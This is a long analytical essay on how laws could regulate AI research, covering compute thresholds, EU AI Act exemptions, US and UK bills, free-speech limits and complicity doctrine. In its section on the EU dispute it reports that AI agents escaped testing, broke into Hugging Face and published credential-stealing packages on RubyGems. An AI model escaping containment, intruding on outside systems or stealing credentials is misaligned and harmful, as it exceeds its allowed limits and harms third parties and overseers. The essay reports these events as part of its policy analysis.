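American biology rules are enforced mainly through federal funding. They bind scientists and institutions that accept it, and the main penalty is losing it. The 2026 policy states that Congress would have to act before the government could stop all such research, including privately funded work. That gap is tolerable, though not ideal, in a field that depends heavily on grants, but the riskiest AI projects belong to companies that would barely be affected by losing one. A licensing scheme for AI would therefore need a statute that binds everyone, as the British embryo law does, even if it took its definitions from the American rules.

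Biologists also work with physical materials that can be locked up. They have to get a dangerous virus from somewhere and keep it in a suitable laboratory, and embryos for research come mostly from patients at licensed clinics. An AI researcher needs chips and perhaps the files that make up a trained model, but the files are easy to copy and a new training method is only an idea. Even in biology, the American rules mostly cover only work with physical material. The 2026 policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even the use of software to design new germs, unless foreign institutions or people on a government list are involved. It applies again once someone proposes to make the germ. AI research has no similar step from design to physical object, except perhaps the start of a large training run.

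Speed is another problem. A 90-day review is bearable for a three-year experiment, but when agents devise one experiment after another, as in the April project, reviewing each one would stop the work. Reviewers would have to approve whole programmes with conditions and rely on inspections afterwards. The delay may be more acceptable than it looks, since Amodei also proposed a wait of up to 90 days.

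The most serious difference from biology is that AI methods are general. Most virologists do not need to make a virus spread more easily, so a rule against doing so leaves them plenty to study. In AI, the worrying result is a system that learns better, and almost everybody in the field is trying to produce one. A list of forbidden results like the one in biology would either cover the whole field or need a threshold for how much improvement is too much. Experts could not always tell beforehand whether a project would cross that threshold because, as Scher reports, many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones.

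## The case for regulating large systems and leaving research free

If lawmakers regulated the large systems that research produces and left the research itself alone, they would not have to decide how much improvement is too much. Companies would have to test their biggest models, report accidents, protect the models from theft and, under the strictest proposals, satisfy an outside examiner. Scientists could study and publish what they liked. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the EU's AI Act, takes roughly this view. He prefers clearer rules and deterrent fines for irresponsible companies to a ban on research, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026).

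The main attraction of regulating large systems is that officials can observe what they are regulating. A training run leaves records of chips, electricity and money, and examiners can test the finished model. An inspector can establish that a company ran 10,000 chips for three months without a theory about where superintelligence will come from.

The duties would also fall on very few organisations. The main American bill of this kind is the FRONTIER Act. One of its sponsors, Representative Scott Franklin, says it covers only "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. This should reduce the chilling effect, because a large company can pay lawyers to work through a doubtful case, while a doctoral student will probably pick another topic.

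### How a compute threshold leaves universities out

A compute threshold works like a research exemption that nobody has to apply for. The FRONTIER Act and California's existing law both start at 10^26 operations, where an operation is one addition or multiplication. The total for a language model is roughly 6 times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in its training text. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter when the model predicts a token and about four more when the training program corrects the prediction.

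Suppose a university group trains a model with 7 billion parameters on 140 billion tokens, which is ambitious for a university. The total is:

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^11) ≈ 5.9 × 10^21 operations

The threshold of 10^26 operations is about 17,000 times the size of the group's run. On 16 H100 chips, which MIRI compares to a well-funded university cluster, the run would take about 11 days, while reaching the threshold would take more than 500 years. The EU applies its strictest duties from 10^25 operations, which is still about 1,700 times the size of the run. Because these gaps are so large, the group can know that the law doesn't cover its run even if its estimate of the run's size is far off.

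The answer is less obvious if the group downloads a company's free model and adjusts it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts the original training run together with later changes, so a week's work on a very large model might produce a new "frontier model". The bill mostly solves this by applying its heavier duties only to developers that also had revenues above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over the previous three years. Assessment by licensed outside examiners starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Many universities would exceed the $50 million revenue threshold, but they spend far less than $1 billion on AI.

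Requiring revenue as well as spending leaves a gap, because a company could spend billions on superintelligence, sell nothing and avoid the heavier duties. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, initially planned to release no product until it had built superintelligence.

Thresholds also go out of date. At the rate of improvement that MIRI's drafters assumed, in about two years a company will need only 10^25 operations to match a model that takes 10^26 today. The university group would need about nine years to match it with a run of its present size. A fixed threshold would stop covering dangerous company models long before university groups could train such models. The FRONTIER Act requires officials to consider efficiency when they review the threshold, but it allows them only to raise it, and efficiency gains would require them to lower it.

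### What research exemptions protect

Legislators can also exempt research explicitly, whatever its size. They then have to decide what counts as research, and existing laws use quite different tests.

The EU's AI Act applies partly according to purpose, and Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The exclusion can cover companies as well as universities, but only while science remains the sole purpose. According to *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025), researchers may lose this protection through ordinary academic habits. They often post their code and models online with their papers, where anyone can use them for something else, and this could make the researchers liable under the Act. A separate exemption for free and open-source systems helps many of them,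 but it doesn't cover high-risk uses.

Article 2(8) excludes from the Act all research, testing and development that takes place before a system or model goes on the market or into service, even if the aim is purely commercial. As *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) explains, this exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The hospital group could therefore let an agent redesign its scan reader without the Act applying. It could probably also install the reader in the hospital for technical checks, but using it for its clinical purpose might count as real-world testing, judging by the distinction in *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*.

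New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, exempts research by type of institution. Accredited colleges and universities do not count as large developers to the extent that they are engaging in academic research, so a university that trained a huge model for a commercial partner would lose its protection for that work. The clause does not protect independent researchers or nonprofit laboratories, even if their work is academic. If a university transferred all its rights in a model to a company, the company would take on the duties. The clause has little effect for now because hardly any university could afford a model large enough to be covered. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, has no such clause and relies on its thresholds of 10^26 operations or $100 million of computing.

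American export controls exempt research that is open to publication. Showing controlled technology to a foreign student in Boston can count as exporting it, so universities need an exemption to function. The "fundamental research" exclusion covers technology and software that arise from research in science, engineering or mathematics and that the researchers intend to publish. The results must be of a kind ordinarily published and shared widely, and the researchers must not have accepted limits on publication for commercial or national security reasons. A company laboratory therefore qualifies if its scientists are free to publish, while a university laboratory stops qualifying if its sponsor may suppress the results. The sponsor may still briefly check a paper for its own trade secrets or for patentable inventions. The exclusion does not cover physical equipment or confidential technology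 received from others.

An openness test for accelerants would protect a mathematician who publishes a cheaper way to train research agents, but not a company's secret work on the same problem. Many people would find this fair, though it protects the kind of disclosure that is hardest to undo. A company could also gain the exemption by publishing its most dangerous results. Export controls can allow openness because they mainly protect an advantage over other countries, and published knowledge no longer gives one. A law against superintelligence has to account for what everyone can do, including people at home.

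### The European dispute over escaped agents

The EU's AI Office, which enforces the Act's rules for the most capable models, has already run into the limits of the timing test. After agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations during tests in the summer, the Office judged the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and formally requested information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. But Article 2(8) exempts testing. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing. He thinks it is a stretch to argue that an agent has been put into service because it escaped.

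The exception for real-world testing does not obviously help the Commission. The Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and nobody at OpenAI intended its agents to steal from Hugging Face. Read literally, the Act could cover a company that carefully arranged a trial on outside computers but would not cover one that let its agents out by accident.

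A Commission official offered a compromise in which the Office won't enforce the Act during testing but can act once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. This is sensible policy, but the exemption depends on whether a company has released a model, regardless of what the model does to other people before then. The Commission also told Soares that developers' duties last from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, sees no consensus on how the Office's powers apply to unreleased models, because the Act is built like a product safety law.

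LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* describes a middle position, held by some lawyers, that developers must follow the Act while building a model for sale in the EU, but the regulator cannot enforce it against them until they release the model. This position leaves out models that a company never means to release. The main attacker in the Hugging Face case was one of these, an internal OpenAI model "not intended for public release". LawAI thinks the incident probably falls under the Act anyway, because agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model on 9 July while the incident was under way. So the regulator's authority over one of the year's most serious AI accidents may depend on whether a released model was also involved.

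OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face break-in. It did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a library of shared software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. LawAI suspects that uncertainty about the scope of the duty to report was partly to blame. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Office may open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic this month or in January. The courts may eventually settle how far the exemption goes.

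The exemption could matter even more for automated AI research, which can happen without any system escaping or even being sold. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives arguments for and against the Act covering models that a company uses only internally. One argument for coverage is that a company also puts a system into service when it supplies that system for its own use in the EU. However, the leading laboratories do most of their automated AI research in America.

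The wording of the exemption for science in Article 2(6) fits a model that only improves other AI models better than it fits a chatbot, because such a model's sole purpose is research and development. A court could avoid this problem by holding that work on a company's next product isn't "scientific" research, and the Act's preamble does treat product-oriented research separately. But Article 2(8) would still protect that work until the product came out.

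### American proposals in late 2026

The FRONTIER Act avoids the European problem because it applies before a model is released. Large developers would have to publish how they decide whether to use a model internally and whether to deploy it, and an outside auditor would check each year that they followed their own rules. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk lists help with weapons, serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, and models that evade control, but not automated AI research. The bill is still in committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*, and like the Sanders-Casar bill it will lapse in early January.

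In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed an Advanced AI Framework that covers a wider set of risks. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, so a company with no sales could still be covered. Developers would have to test for several risks, including automated research that could speed up or amplify the dangers from biological weapons, hacking or loss of control. They would also have to publish a risk report every six months that includes any internal model substantially riskier than the ones they sell.

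The draft bill that Anthropic then circulated in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, disappointed many safety advocates. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department or to the independent evaluators. The court would also have to consider the harm of blocking the model (Hashim, *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, 2026). Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, complains that the draft does not require the court to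 consider the harm of allowing it.

The evaluators would need no licence, and the laboratories could pay them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects them to compete by offering the least bothersome audit at the lowest price. Anthropic had warned against such "evaluator shopping" in its June framework and suggested exploring a licensing system. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company has since promised to rewrite the part of the draft that would override some state laws.

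Hashim nevertheless thinks the draft deals better than the FRONTIER Act with containment failures and automated AI research. I doubt it would give the government much control over that research. If the government can stop a model only when mass harm is imminent, it can't stop one just for making AI improve twice as fast. The government would learn more about automated research but could rarely interrupt it.

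The newest proposal is the *AI Threat Prevention Act* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI. The institute published Hamza Chaudhry's text on 4 December. According to the summary, the act would require independent safety testing before companies use or deploy AI systems that could enable cyberattacks, help build weapons or evade human control, and would ban the most dangerous ones. Because the testing rule applies to use as well as deployment, it should cover a model that stays inside the company.

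The summary does not specify whether the outright bans cover research. A ban on using or deploying a system could still allow a laboratory to train it and an examiner to study it under controlled conditions, depending on how the law defined "use". If the bans also covered development or possession, they would create the same difficulties for safety researchers and outside testers as the Sanders-Casar bill. Either way, the summary mentions bans on systems but not on research goals, so theoretical work would probably remain legal.

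### Progress before release or below the threshold

The main objection to this approach is that the dangerous progress may happen before any of these rules apply. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. A model that can do research could spend those months improving its successor, and a test on the day of release would come too late. Progress can also come from experiments far below any threshold, especially if important innovations need little computation.

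Defenders can answer the point about release by regulating internal use, as the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's framework do. But the internal use that worries people most is research. Lawmakers can't exempt all research and also regulate AI systems that do research, so they would have to narrow the exemption, most obviously by removing it for the largest developers. Universities, hospitals and small companies would stay outside the law because of who they are, and nobody would have to decide whether their work was scientific.

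A 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper argues that the threshold for regulation should depend mainly on the organisation instead of the model, for example on its yearly spending on AI research or computing. LawAI wants California to make frontier developers report serious incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, including unreleased ones and those still in training. One reason is that nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the main model in the Hugging Face attack was trained with more than 10^26 operations, and another is that smaller models will probably overtake today's best ones soon. When Anthropic endorsed California's law, it called the threshold only "an acceptable starting point", and its June framework suggests that lawmakers might eventually add a threshold based on what models can do.

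A rule based on spending would cover a small experiment at a leading laboratory but not the same experiment at a university. The leading laboratory can apply a successful method to a very large model the following week, which is a reason to treat them differently even though it may look unfair. A small, secretive group would still escape the rule, at least until it needed enough computing to cross the threshold, and more efficient training keeps delaying that point.

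People who think automated AI research is itself the danger will not be satisfied with tests and reports, which let the research continue. They could still use this approach to decide whom the law covers. Congress could, for example, apply Dario Amodei's waiting period, or a limit on unsupervised AI experiments, only to companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI. Congress would still have to define automated research, but a vague definition would worry only those few companies rather than computer scientists in general.

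## The case against any ban on research

Even a ban that applied only to a few rich companies would make some research a crime, and several groups oppose that on principle. ITIF (2026), a Washington think tank on technology policy, fears losing the benefits of more capable AI. Libertarian writers at Reason would rather punish harm than ban research, and the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warns that government rules on AI can damage free expression. Most of these critics would still accept some law. ITIF, for instance, supports more safety research, testing and security work alongside the development of better AI, not in place of it.

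### Punishing harm instead of research

A researcher who finds a better way to train AI has not hurt anyone. Harm follows only if somebody else uses the method to build a dangerous system, and the system then escapes or somebody misuses it. The law can hold those people responsible for their own choices. Hacking is already a crime, and a legislature could also make it a crime to carelessly let an AI system escape. A jury could work out who left a test environment connected to the internet, but it would have much more trouble deciding whether a new kind of memory had brought superintelligence closer.

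The virologist Angela Rasmussen, whom Marcus quotes approvingly, thinks "we should ban banning things based on hypothetical risks". Criminal law does punish some conduct before it causes harm, such as drunk driving or preparing a terrorist attack. But drunk driving has a long record of killing people, and the offence of preparing an attack requires an intention to commit or assist terrorism. Most research that a ban on accelerants would cover has no such record and involves no such intention.

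The weakness of this position is that it assumes the legal system will still work after the harm. That is reasonable for hacking and even for a serious accident, but much less so for a superintelligent system that could evade the police. The threat of later punishment also does little to deter people who expect either to succeed or to be beyond the reach of punishment.

### What a ban could cost

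ITIF's president, Daniel Castro, argues that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. He thinks the benefits are already tangible and many of the worst risks are speculative. He also expects a ban to weaken American national security. For example, defenders who use AI to find flaws in their own software would be limited to today's models while attackers abroad got better ones.

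According to Pinsent Masons, Alex Sobel accepts that AI promises vast benefits for science and medicine but says superintelligence "is different" because it would be an entity in its own right and not a tool. This is a good answer to objections to banning superintelligence, but it doesn't address objections to banning accelerants, which Leahy and Alfour would class among the precursors they admit are often dual-use. Automated research that produced a better general model would probably produce a better model for designing drugs too.

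A rough calculation shows what the two sides would have to believe. Suppose a ban delays by five years some treatments that would save 100,000 lives a year, and so costs 500,000 lives. About 8.2 billion people are alive today. If the ban lowers the probability of human extinction by some amount, the expected number of lives it saves is that amount times 8.2 billion. The two are equal when the reduction is:

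500,000 ÷ 8,200,000,000 ≈ 0.00006

Anyone who thinks the ban would reduce the risk by more than about 1 in 16,000 should accept the delay, even without counting future generations. But if AI would do far more for medicine, and could prevent a quarter of the world's roughly 60 million deaths a year, the same delay would mean 75 million more deaths. The ban would then have to reduce the risk by about 0.9 percentage points to justify the delay.

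So the argument from lost benefits should persuade only someone who has very high hopes for AI in medicine or seriously doubts that a ban would make anyone safer. Castro has those hopes, and he also thinks an American ban would do nothing to remove the underlying risks.

University researchers fear, more specifically, that they will lose the models they study. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that banned no research but required developers of large models to follow safety protocols and made them liable for some misuse. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li warned that it would "cripple public sector and academic AI research", as Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill* reported. If companies stopped releasing free models for fear of being sued, academics would have far fewer models to study. Dean Ball and two co-authors then drafted a federal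 bill to override what From the New World, a newsletter, called "de-facto bans on open research and publishing", a phrase that uses the word "ban" very loosely. The governor vetoed SB 1047, so Li's prediction was never tested.

### When code counts as speech

American opponents of a research ban would also go to court. The First Amendment protects speech, and in two cases about encryption, judges began to work out how far it protects computer code.

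Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He wanted to publish a paper about it along with its source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The government classed encryption software as a munition, so he needed a licence. In 1996 a federal court in California ruled that source code is speech. An appeals panel agreed in 1999, partly because programmers use source code to explain ideas to each other. The appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before they did, and the panel's ruling never became binding.

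Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on a website for his students. In his case, another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code because people use it to exchange ideas. But the court added that judges should also consider what the code does when run, and it sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules were lawful.

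In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) apply these cases to AI and conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms for training and running a model, because engineers write and discuss them. It probably doesn't protect the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, because these instruct a machine and nobody uses them to express ideas to another person. Company research may also get less protection than university research. Their view is more persuasive because they want AI restrictions to survive in court, and Scher is the lead author of MIRI's draft agreement.

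The government can still restrict protected speech, but a law aimed at particular ideas must be narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest, a test few laws pass. A law aimed at what code does, whatever ideas it expresses, needs only a substantial connection to an important interest. Since Bernstein's case, judges have usually applied this easier test to software. In 2001, for example, an appeals court applied it when upholding an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. Judges would probably also apply it to a ban on letting AI agents redesign general-purpose models.

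### Experiments, publication and the hydrogen bomb

Suppose a laboratory uses AI agents to improve a training method, and its researchers then write a paper about the result. The government could probably forbid the first step, because running the agents is conduct, even though it produces knowledge. American courts have never recognised a general right to experiment. Some scholars think courts should recognise one, because the freedom to publish means little if the state can stop the work that gives scientists something to publish. Conduct and speech are also harder to separate in AI than in chemistry, because much of an AI experiment is writing code. A court would have to distinguish the text of a training program from the act of running it.

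Forbidding the paper would be much harder. American judges presume that the government violates the Constitution when it stops a publication in advance. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read that case to mean that the government can stop a publication only if it would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. They think a scheme for classifying AI research would have to pass this test. An American law that carried out MIRI's proposed ban on publishing prohibited research would have to pass it too.

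The closest precedent dates from 1979, when The Progressive, a small political magazine, planned to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The writer, Howard Morland, had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews, without access to secret documents. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked the article, reasoning that the risk of helping to bring about a nuclear war outweighed the damage to press freedom if he was wrong. About six months later, a newspaper printed a letter containing much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and the magazine ran the article.

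People who fear superintelligence can use the judge's reasoning almost word for word, but they lack evidence of the kind available for the hydrogen bomb, whose effects were well known. Nobody can show what a particular training method will lead to. Mark and Scher concede that no clear precedent allows the government to block publication over a speculative risk, even an existential one. They wrote before the break-ins of summer 2026, which would help the government's case somewhat. But proof that AI agents can hack a company falls far short of proof that a given paper would cause irreparable harm.

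Mark and Scher expect a licensing scheme for releasing models to do better in court. It would need clear standards, quick decisions and access to a judge, and the government would have to justify each refusal. They also point to a 2010 case in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that the groups were about to attack. That decision helps a government worried about speculative harm, but it helps less against a scientist who publishes for everyone, because the case involved people who wanted to work directly with the groups.

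Scientists have sometimes withheld dangerous results without a law requiring it. In 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and some colleagues held back several papers that might have helped Germany build an atomic bomb. One reported that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists had measured graphite incorrectly and used heavy water instead, but never obtained enough of it. Opponents of a ban can cite this as voluntary restraint that worked, though Szilard and his colleagues shared an enemy and, unlike AI companies, were not competing for customers.

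### Crimes that people can recognise in advance

American courts strike down a criminal law if ordinary people have to guess what it means, or if it is so loose that prosecutors can pick whom to charge. They are stricter when the law affects speech. In 2015 the Supreme Court threw out a clause that lengthened sentences for people with past crimes involving "serious potential risk" of injury. To apply it, judges had to imagine an ordinary version of each crime and estimate how dangerous it was. Judges would have to make a harder estimate to decide what "could lead to" superintelligence under the American bill, because there is no ordinary case to imagine.

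The bill's defenders could reply that the Court also said laws about risk are usually acceptable when they apply to what a defendant actually did. Prosecutors could therefore rely on the listed traits and on tests of the actual system. Their case would be stronger if the bill punished only people who knew that a system had such a trait, because a knowledge requirement makes a vague law less likely to punish someone without warning.

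Britain has a similar rule in Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights. People must be able to foresee what the law will punish, with a lawyer's help if necessary. The European Court of Human Rights tolerates general words that judges can clarify over time, and it expects professionals to take special care over the risks of their work. A large AI company might therefore struggle to argue that "significantly more likely" is too vague, though a doctoral student would have a stronger argument. The first defendant under clause 6 could face life imprisonment in the case that clarifies the phrase.

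Article 10 of the Convention protects freedom of expression, including academic publication. A state may limit it for reasons such as national security, but the limit must have a clear basis in law and go no further than necessary. A British ban on publishing a training method would have to meet this standard, while a ban on running agents would look more like a rule about conduct. In ControlAI's draft, clause 5 refers to Article 10 so that persuading people to express an opinion doesn't count as manipulation, but clause 6 has no equivalent for researchers.

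European Union law goes further in principle. Article 13 of its Charter of Fundamental Rights states that scientific research "shall be free of constraint", which protects the research itself as well as its publication. The Charter no longer binds Britain, and even inside the Union it allows proportionate limits. Germany's constitution protects research in similar terms, yet in 2010 the country's Constitutional Court upheld strict rules on genetically modified crops although scientists had not settled the long-term risks. Those rules covered registration and liability, and a life sentence would be much harder to defend as proportionate.

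### Crimes that ministers define

Under ControlAI's draft, Parliament would create the crime of pursuing an accelerant, but ministers would decide which research it covers. If the faulty cross-reference in clause 6 were corrected, both Houses would vote on each new list, but they could only accept or reject it, and MPs almost never reject regulations. Civil libertarians argue that elected members should decide, line by line, what conduct can put someone in prison for life.

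British ministers already have powers like this. They can ban a terrorist organisation by order, which makes supporting it a crime. The National Security (State Threats) Bill would create a similar offence of supporting a designated body, according to notes from UK Parliament (2026). Ministers can also add a substance to the list of illegal drugs, and the maximum sentence for supplying the most harmful ones is life in prison.

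These lists name specific items, though, so a chemist can test whether a powder is a listed drug, whereas no test shows whether a project fits a description like "automated AI research". Ministers must also consult an expert council before adding a drug, but clause 6 requires no such advice.

A recent protest case shows that the worry is realistic. The law let the police restrict marches that might cause "serious disruption". In 2023 ministers issued regulations under which anything "more than minor" could count as serious, although the House of Lords had rejected the same change earlier that year. The campaign group Liberty sued, and the High Court ruled the regulations unlawful in 2024. The Court of Appeal agreed a year later.

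That case also shows a safeguard in ControlAI's design. British judges can't strike down an Act of Parliament, only declare that it conflicts with human rights, but they can usually annul regulations. A researcher could therefore ask a court to remove an accelerant from the list. If Parliament named no research goals itself and left every entry to ministers, the whole list would be easier to challenge.

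Dropping the ban on accelerants would not settle the argument about how much ministers should decide, because the government's own plans raise a related concern. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a proposed clause that would give the government "very broad discretion" to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.

American law allows Congress to leave details to officials if it gives them an intelligible principle to follow. In 1991 the Supreme Court upheld the attorney general's power to ban new drugs temporarily, even though using it created new crimes. But since 2022 the Court has required Congress to speak clearly when it delegates questions of great economic importance, and since 2024 judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of its own powers. Mark and Scher conclude that no existing agency could classify AI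 research without a new, explicit law.

### A research ban with no test of danger

In January 2025, U.S. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek had alarmed American investors with a cheap and capable model. The bill would forbid Americans to do AI research in China or with any Chinese university, laboratory or company, or to send these institutions "information relating to research" on AI. It avoids most of the difficulty of defining dangerous research because its restrictions apply regardless of danger. The aim was "American economic superiority", according to his office's *Hawley Introduces Legislation to Decouple American AI Development from Communist China*.

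The hospital group would break this law if it worked with a university hospital in Shanghai to improve its scan reader, but an American company could build superintelligence without breaking it, as long as no Chinese institution took part. The bill applies a test of harm to investors but not to researchers. It would ban investors from holding shares in Chinese AI firms that help the military, assist surveillance or are involved in human rights abuses.

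An individual who broke the research ban could be fined up to $1 million and an organisation up to $100 million, and both would lose federal grants and contracts. The bill sets no prison term for research, although wilfully breaking its separate bans on imports and exports would carry the criminal penalties of export-control law. The bill would also add the research offence to immigration law's list of "aggravated felonies", so a permanent resident might face deportation for writing a paper with a colleague in Beijing.

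Gupta and Reddie (2025), in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation*, object that the bill defines AI so broadly that it covers all software. They also expect the bill to damage open-source programming. PyTorch, the most popular library for building neural networks, contains code from Chinese engineers, so an American company could hardly use it without importing Chinese AI. An American who posted code online could be exporting it if a Chinese laboratory downloaded it.

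One analysis reports that 19% of American AI papers have a Chinese co-author, while 10% of Chinese papers have an American one. Both percentages describe the same joint papers, so the difference shows that China published nearly twice as many papers overall, not that Americans seek out collaboration more often, as the analysis concludes. It also means that the ban would affect a larger share of American research than of Chinese research, which is awkward for a bill meant to keep America ahead.

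Gupta and Reddie thought Congress was unlikely to pass the bill without heavy changes. The Senate sent it to the Judiciary Committee on the day Hawley introduced it, and LegiList's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* records no action since. Like the other American bills, the bill will lapse in early January.

The bill shows the danger of valuing clarity above all else in a rule. Scientists can usually tell whether a colleague works for a Chinese university, so they would know whether their work was legal much more easily than under clause 6. But the rule would still punish much harmless work and miss the most dangerous projects.

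### Research that is already illegal

Supporters of a ban reply that the law already forbids some research. Doctors may not infect people without their consent to learn how a disease spreads, however useful the results would be. In a House of Lords debate recorded by Parallel Parliament (2026), a peer cited the treaty against chemical weapons and Mary Warnock's 14-day limit on embryo research, which was set long before scientists could keep embryos alive in the lab for that long.

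Opponents can answer that these laws ban easily recognised physical acts. That is true of keeping an embryo for fifteen days but less true of chemical weapons. The treaty covers any toxic chemical or precursor unless somebody has it for a permitted purpose and in a suitable quantity, so the same chemical can be legal in a factory and illegal in a weapons programme. A British law of 1996 punishes developing chemical weapons with up to life imprisonment. A country can therefore make research a serious crime based on its purpose, as ControlAI wants to do.

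The purposes permitted by the chemical weapons treaty include peaceful research, medicine and protection against chemical weapons. ControlAI's draft has no such exemptions. The treaty is a good precedent for a ban based on purpose if the ban also protects good purposes.

The other main reply is that acting only after harm occurs would be too late. Mark and Scher note that governments usually act after a disaster. The United States created the Federal Aviation Administration after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Air travel survived that accident, but Sobel argues that nobody would control a superintelligent system once it existed. Lord Fairfax, opening another Lords debate in January 2026, feared that Britain might have only about five years to protect itself, according to Parallel Parliament.

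If they are right about the danger, the law must act before anyone is hurt, but it can do that by requiring a licence instead of punishing research. Marcus favours wording by the physicist Anthony Aguirre under which companies could build more general and autonomous systems only after showing an independent authority, "with high assurance", that they could control them. That would put the burden of proof on the builder and would not restrict theoretical work.

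A bill can have flaws and still be worth passing. LawAI makes this point in reply to critics of SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act, both of which it considers far better than the average AI bill. It argues that if such laws fail, the likely result is a worse law or none. This gives little support to ControlAI's draft, because both bills were much milder than a ban on research. But it gives opponents of research bans a reason to support a licensing law now, since a legislature frightened by an accident would probably take less care over what scientists may study.

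## When does research count as contributing? Legal tests and worked cases

Criminal courts have long had to decide when someone who helped with another person's crime should share the blame. A ban on accelerants raises the same problem on a larger scale. To work, it has to pick out the few people who deserve punishment from the thousands who contribute to every advance in AI, most of whom never meet whoever uses it.

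### What the helper wanted and knew

In Leicester in 2011, Ameen Jogee stood at a front door shouting encouragement while his friend stabbed a man to death. A jury convicted both of murder. English courts could then convict a helper who merely foresaw that his companion might kill. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the Supreme Court held that courts had been wrong to adopt this rule three decades earlier. A helper must intend to assist or encourage the crime, and foresight is only evidence of that intention. By this standard, an engineer who sells a research agent isn't guilty just because she realises that a customer might use it illegally.

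The Serious Crime Act 2007 covers people who help with a crime, even if the crime never happens. One of its offences requires an intention to help, and another requires the helper to believe that somebody will commit the crime and that their act will assist it. Defendants can avoid conviction by proving that they acted reasonably. In deciding this, the court considers how serious the expected crime was and what the defendant was trying to do.

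Clause 22 of ControlAI's draft is much stricter, because its defence fails if the defendant could reasonably have known that the work "might" contribute to an offence. The 2007 Act would apply to accelerant research anyway, so Parliament could delete clause 22 and still punish people who knowingly help. The clause mostly extends liability to people who didn't know they were helping.

American courts also require more than knowledge. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Istanbul nightclub sued social media companies for hosting and recommending Islamic State's posts. The companies knew the group used their services, but the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had treated the group like any other user. In 2025 the Court rejected Mexico's claim that American gun makers had aided illegal sales by failing to cut off suspect dealers. Both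 were civil cases, but the Court took its test from criminal law. The maintainers of a free programming library are in much the same position as the social media companies, because dangerous projects are among the library's many users.

The law against material support for terrorism is the main exception. Rafiq Sabir, a Florida doctor, received 25 years in prison for offering to treat wounded al-Qaeda fighters, although he made the offer to an undercover agent and treated nobody. Prosecutors had to show that he knew who the group was, but not that he wanted it to attack anyone. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 2011. People can obey this law fairly easily because the government publishes a list of groups. A government worried about AI could similarly list foreign laboratories and forbid its citizens to work for them, because scientists can check a name much more easily than a prediction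 about superintelligence.

Recklessness is a lower standard than knowledge, but English courts still require the defendant to have recognised the risk. In *R v G* (2003), two boys aged 11 and 12 set fire to newspapers behind a shop, expecting the fire to burn itself out, and caused about £1 million of damage. The House of Lords quashed their convictions because they hadn't recognised the risk. Clause 8 of the British draft drops this requirement. It also lets prosecutors prove recklessness by showing that a developer ignored ministers' precautions in a way connected with the risk, unless the developer produces evidence to the contrary.

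### How much the help mattered

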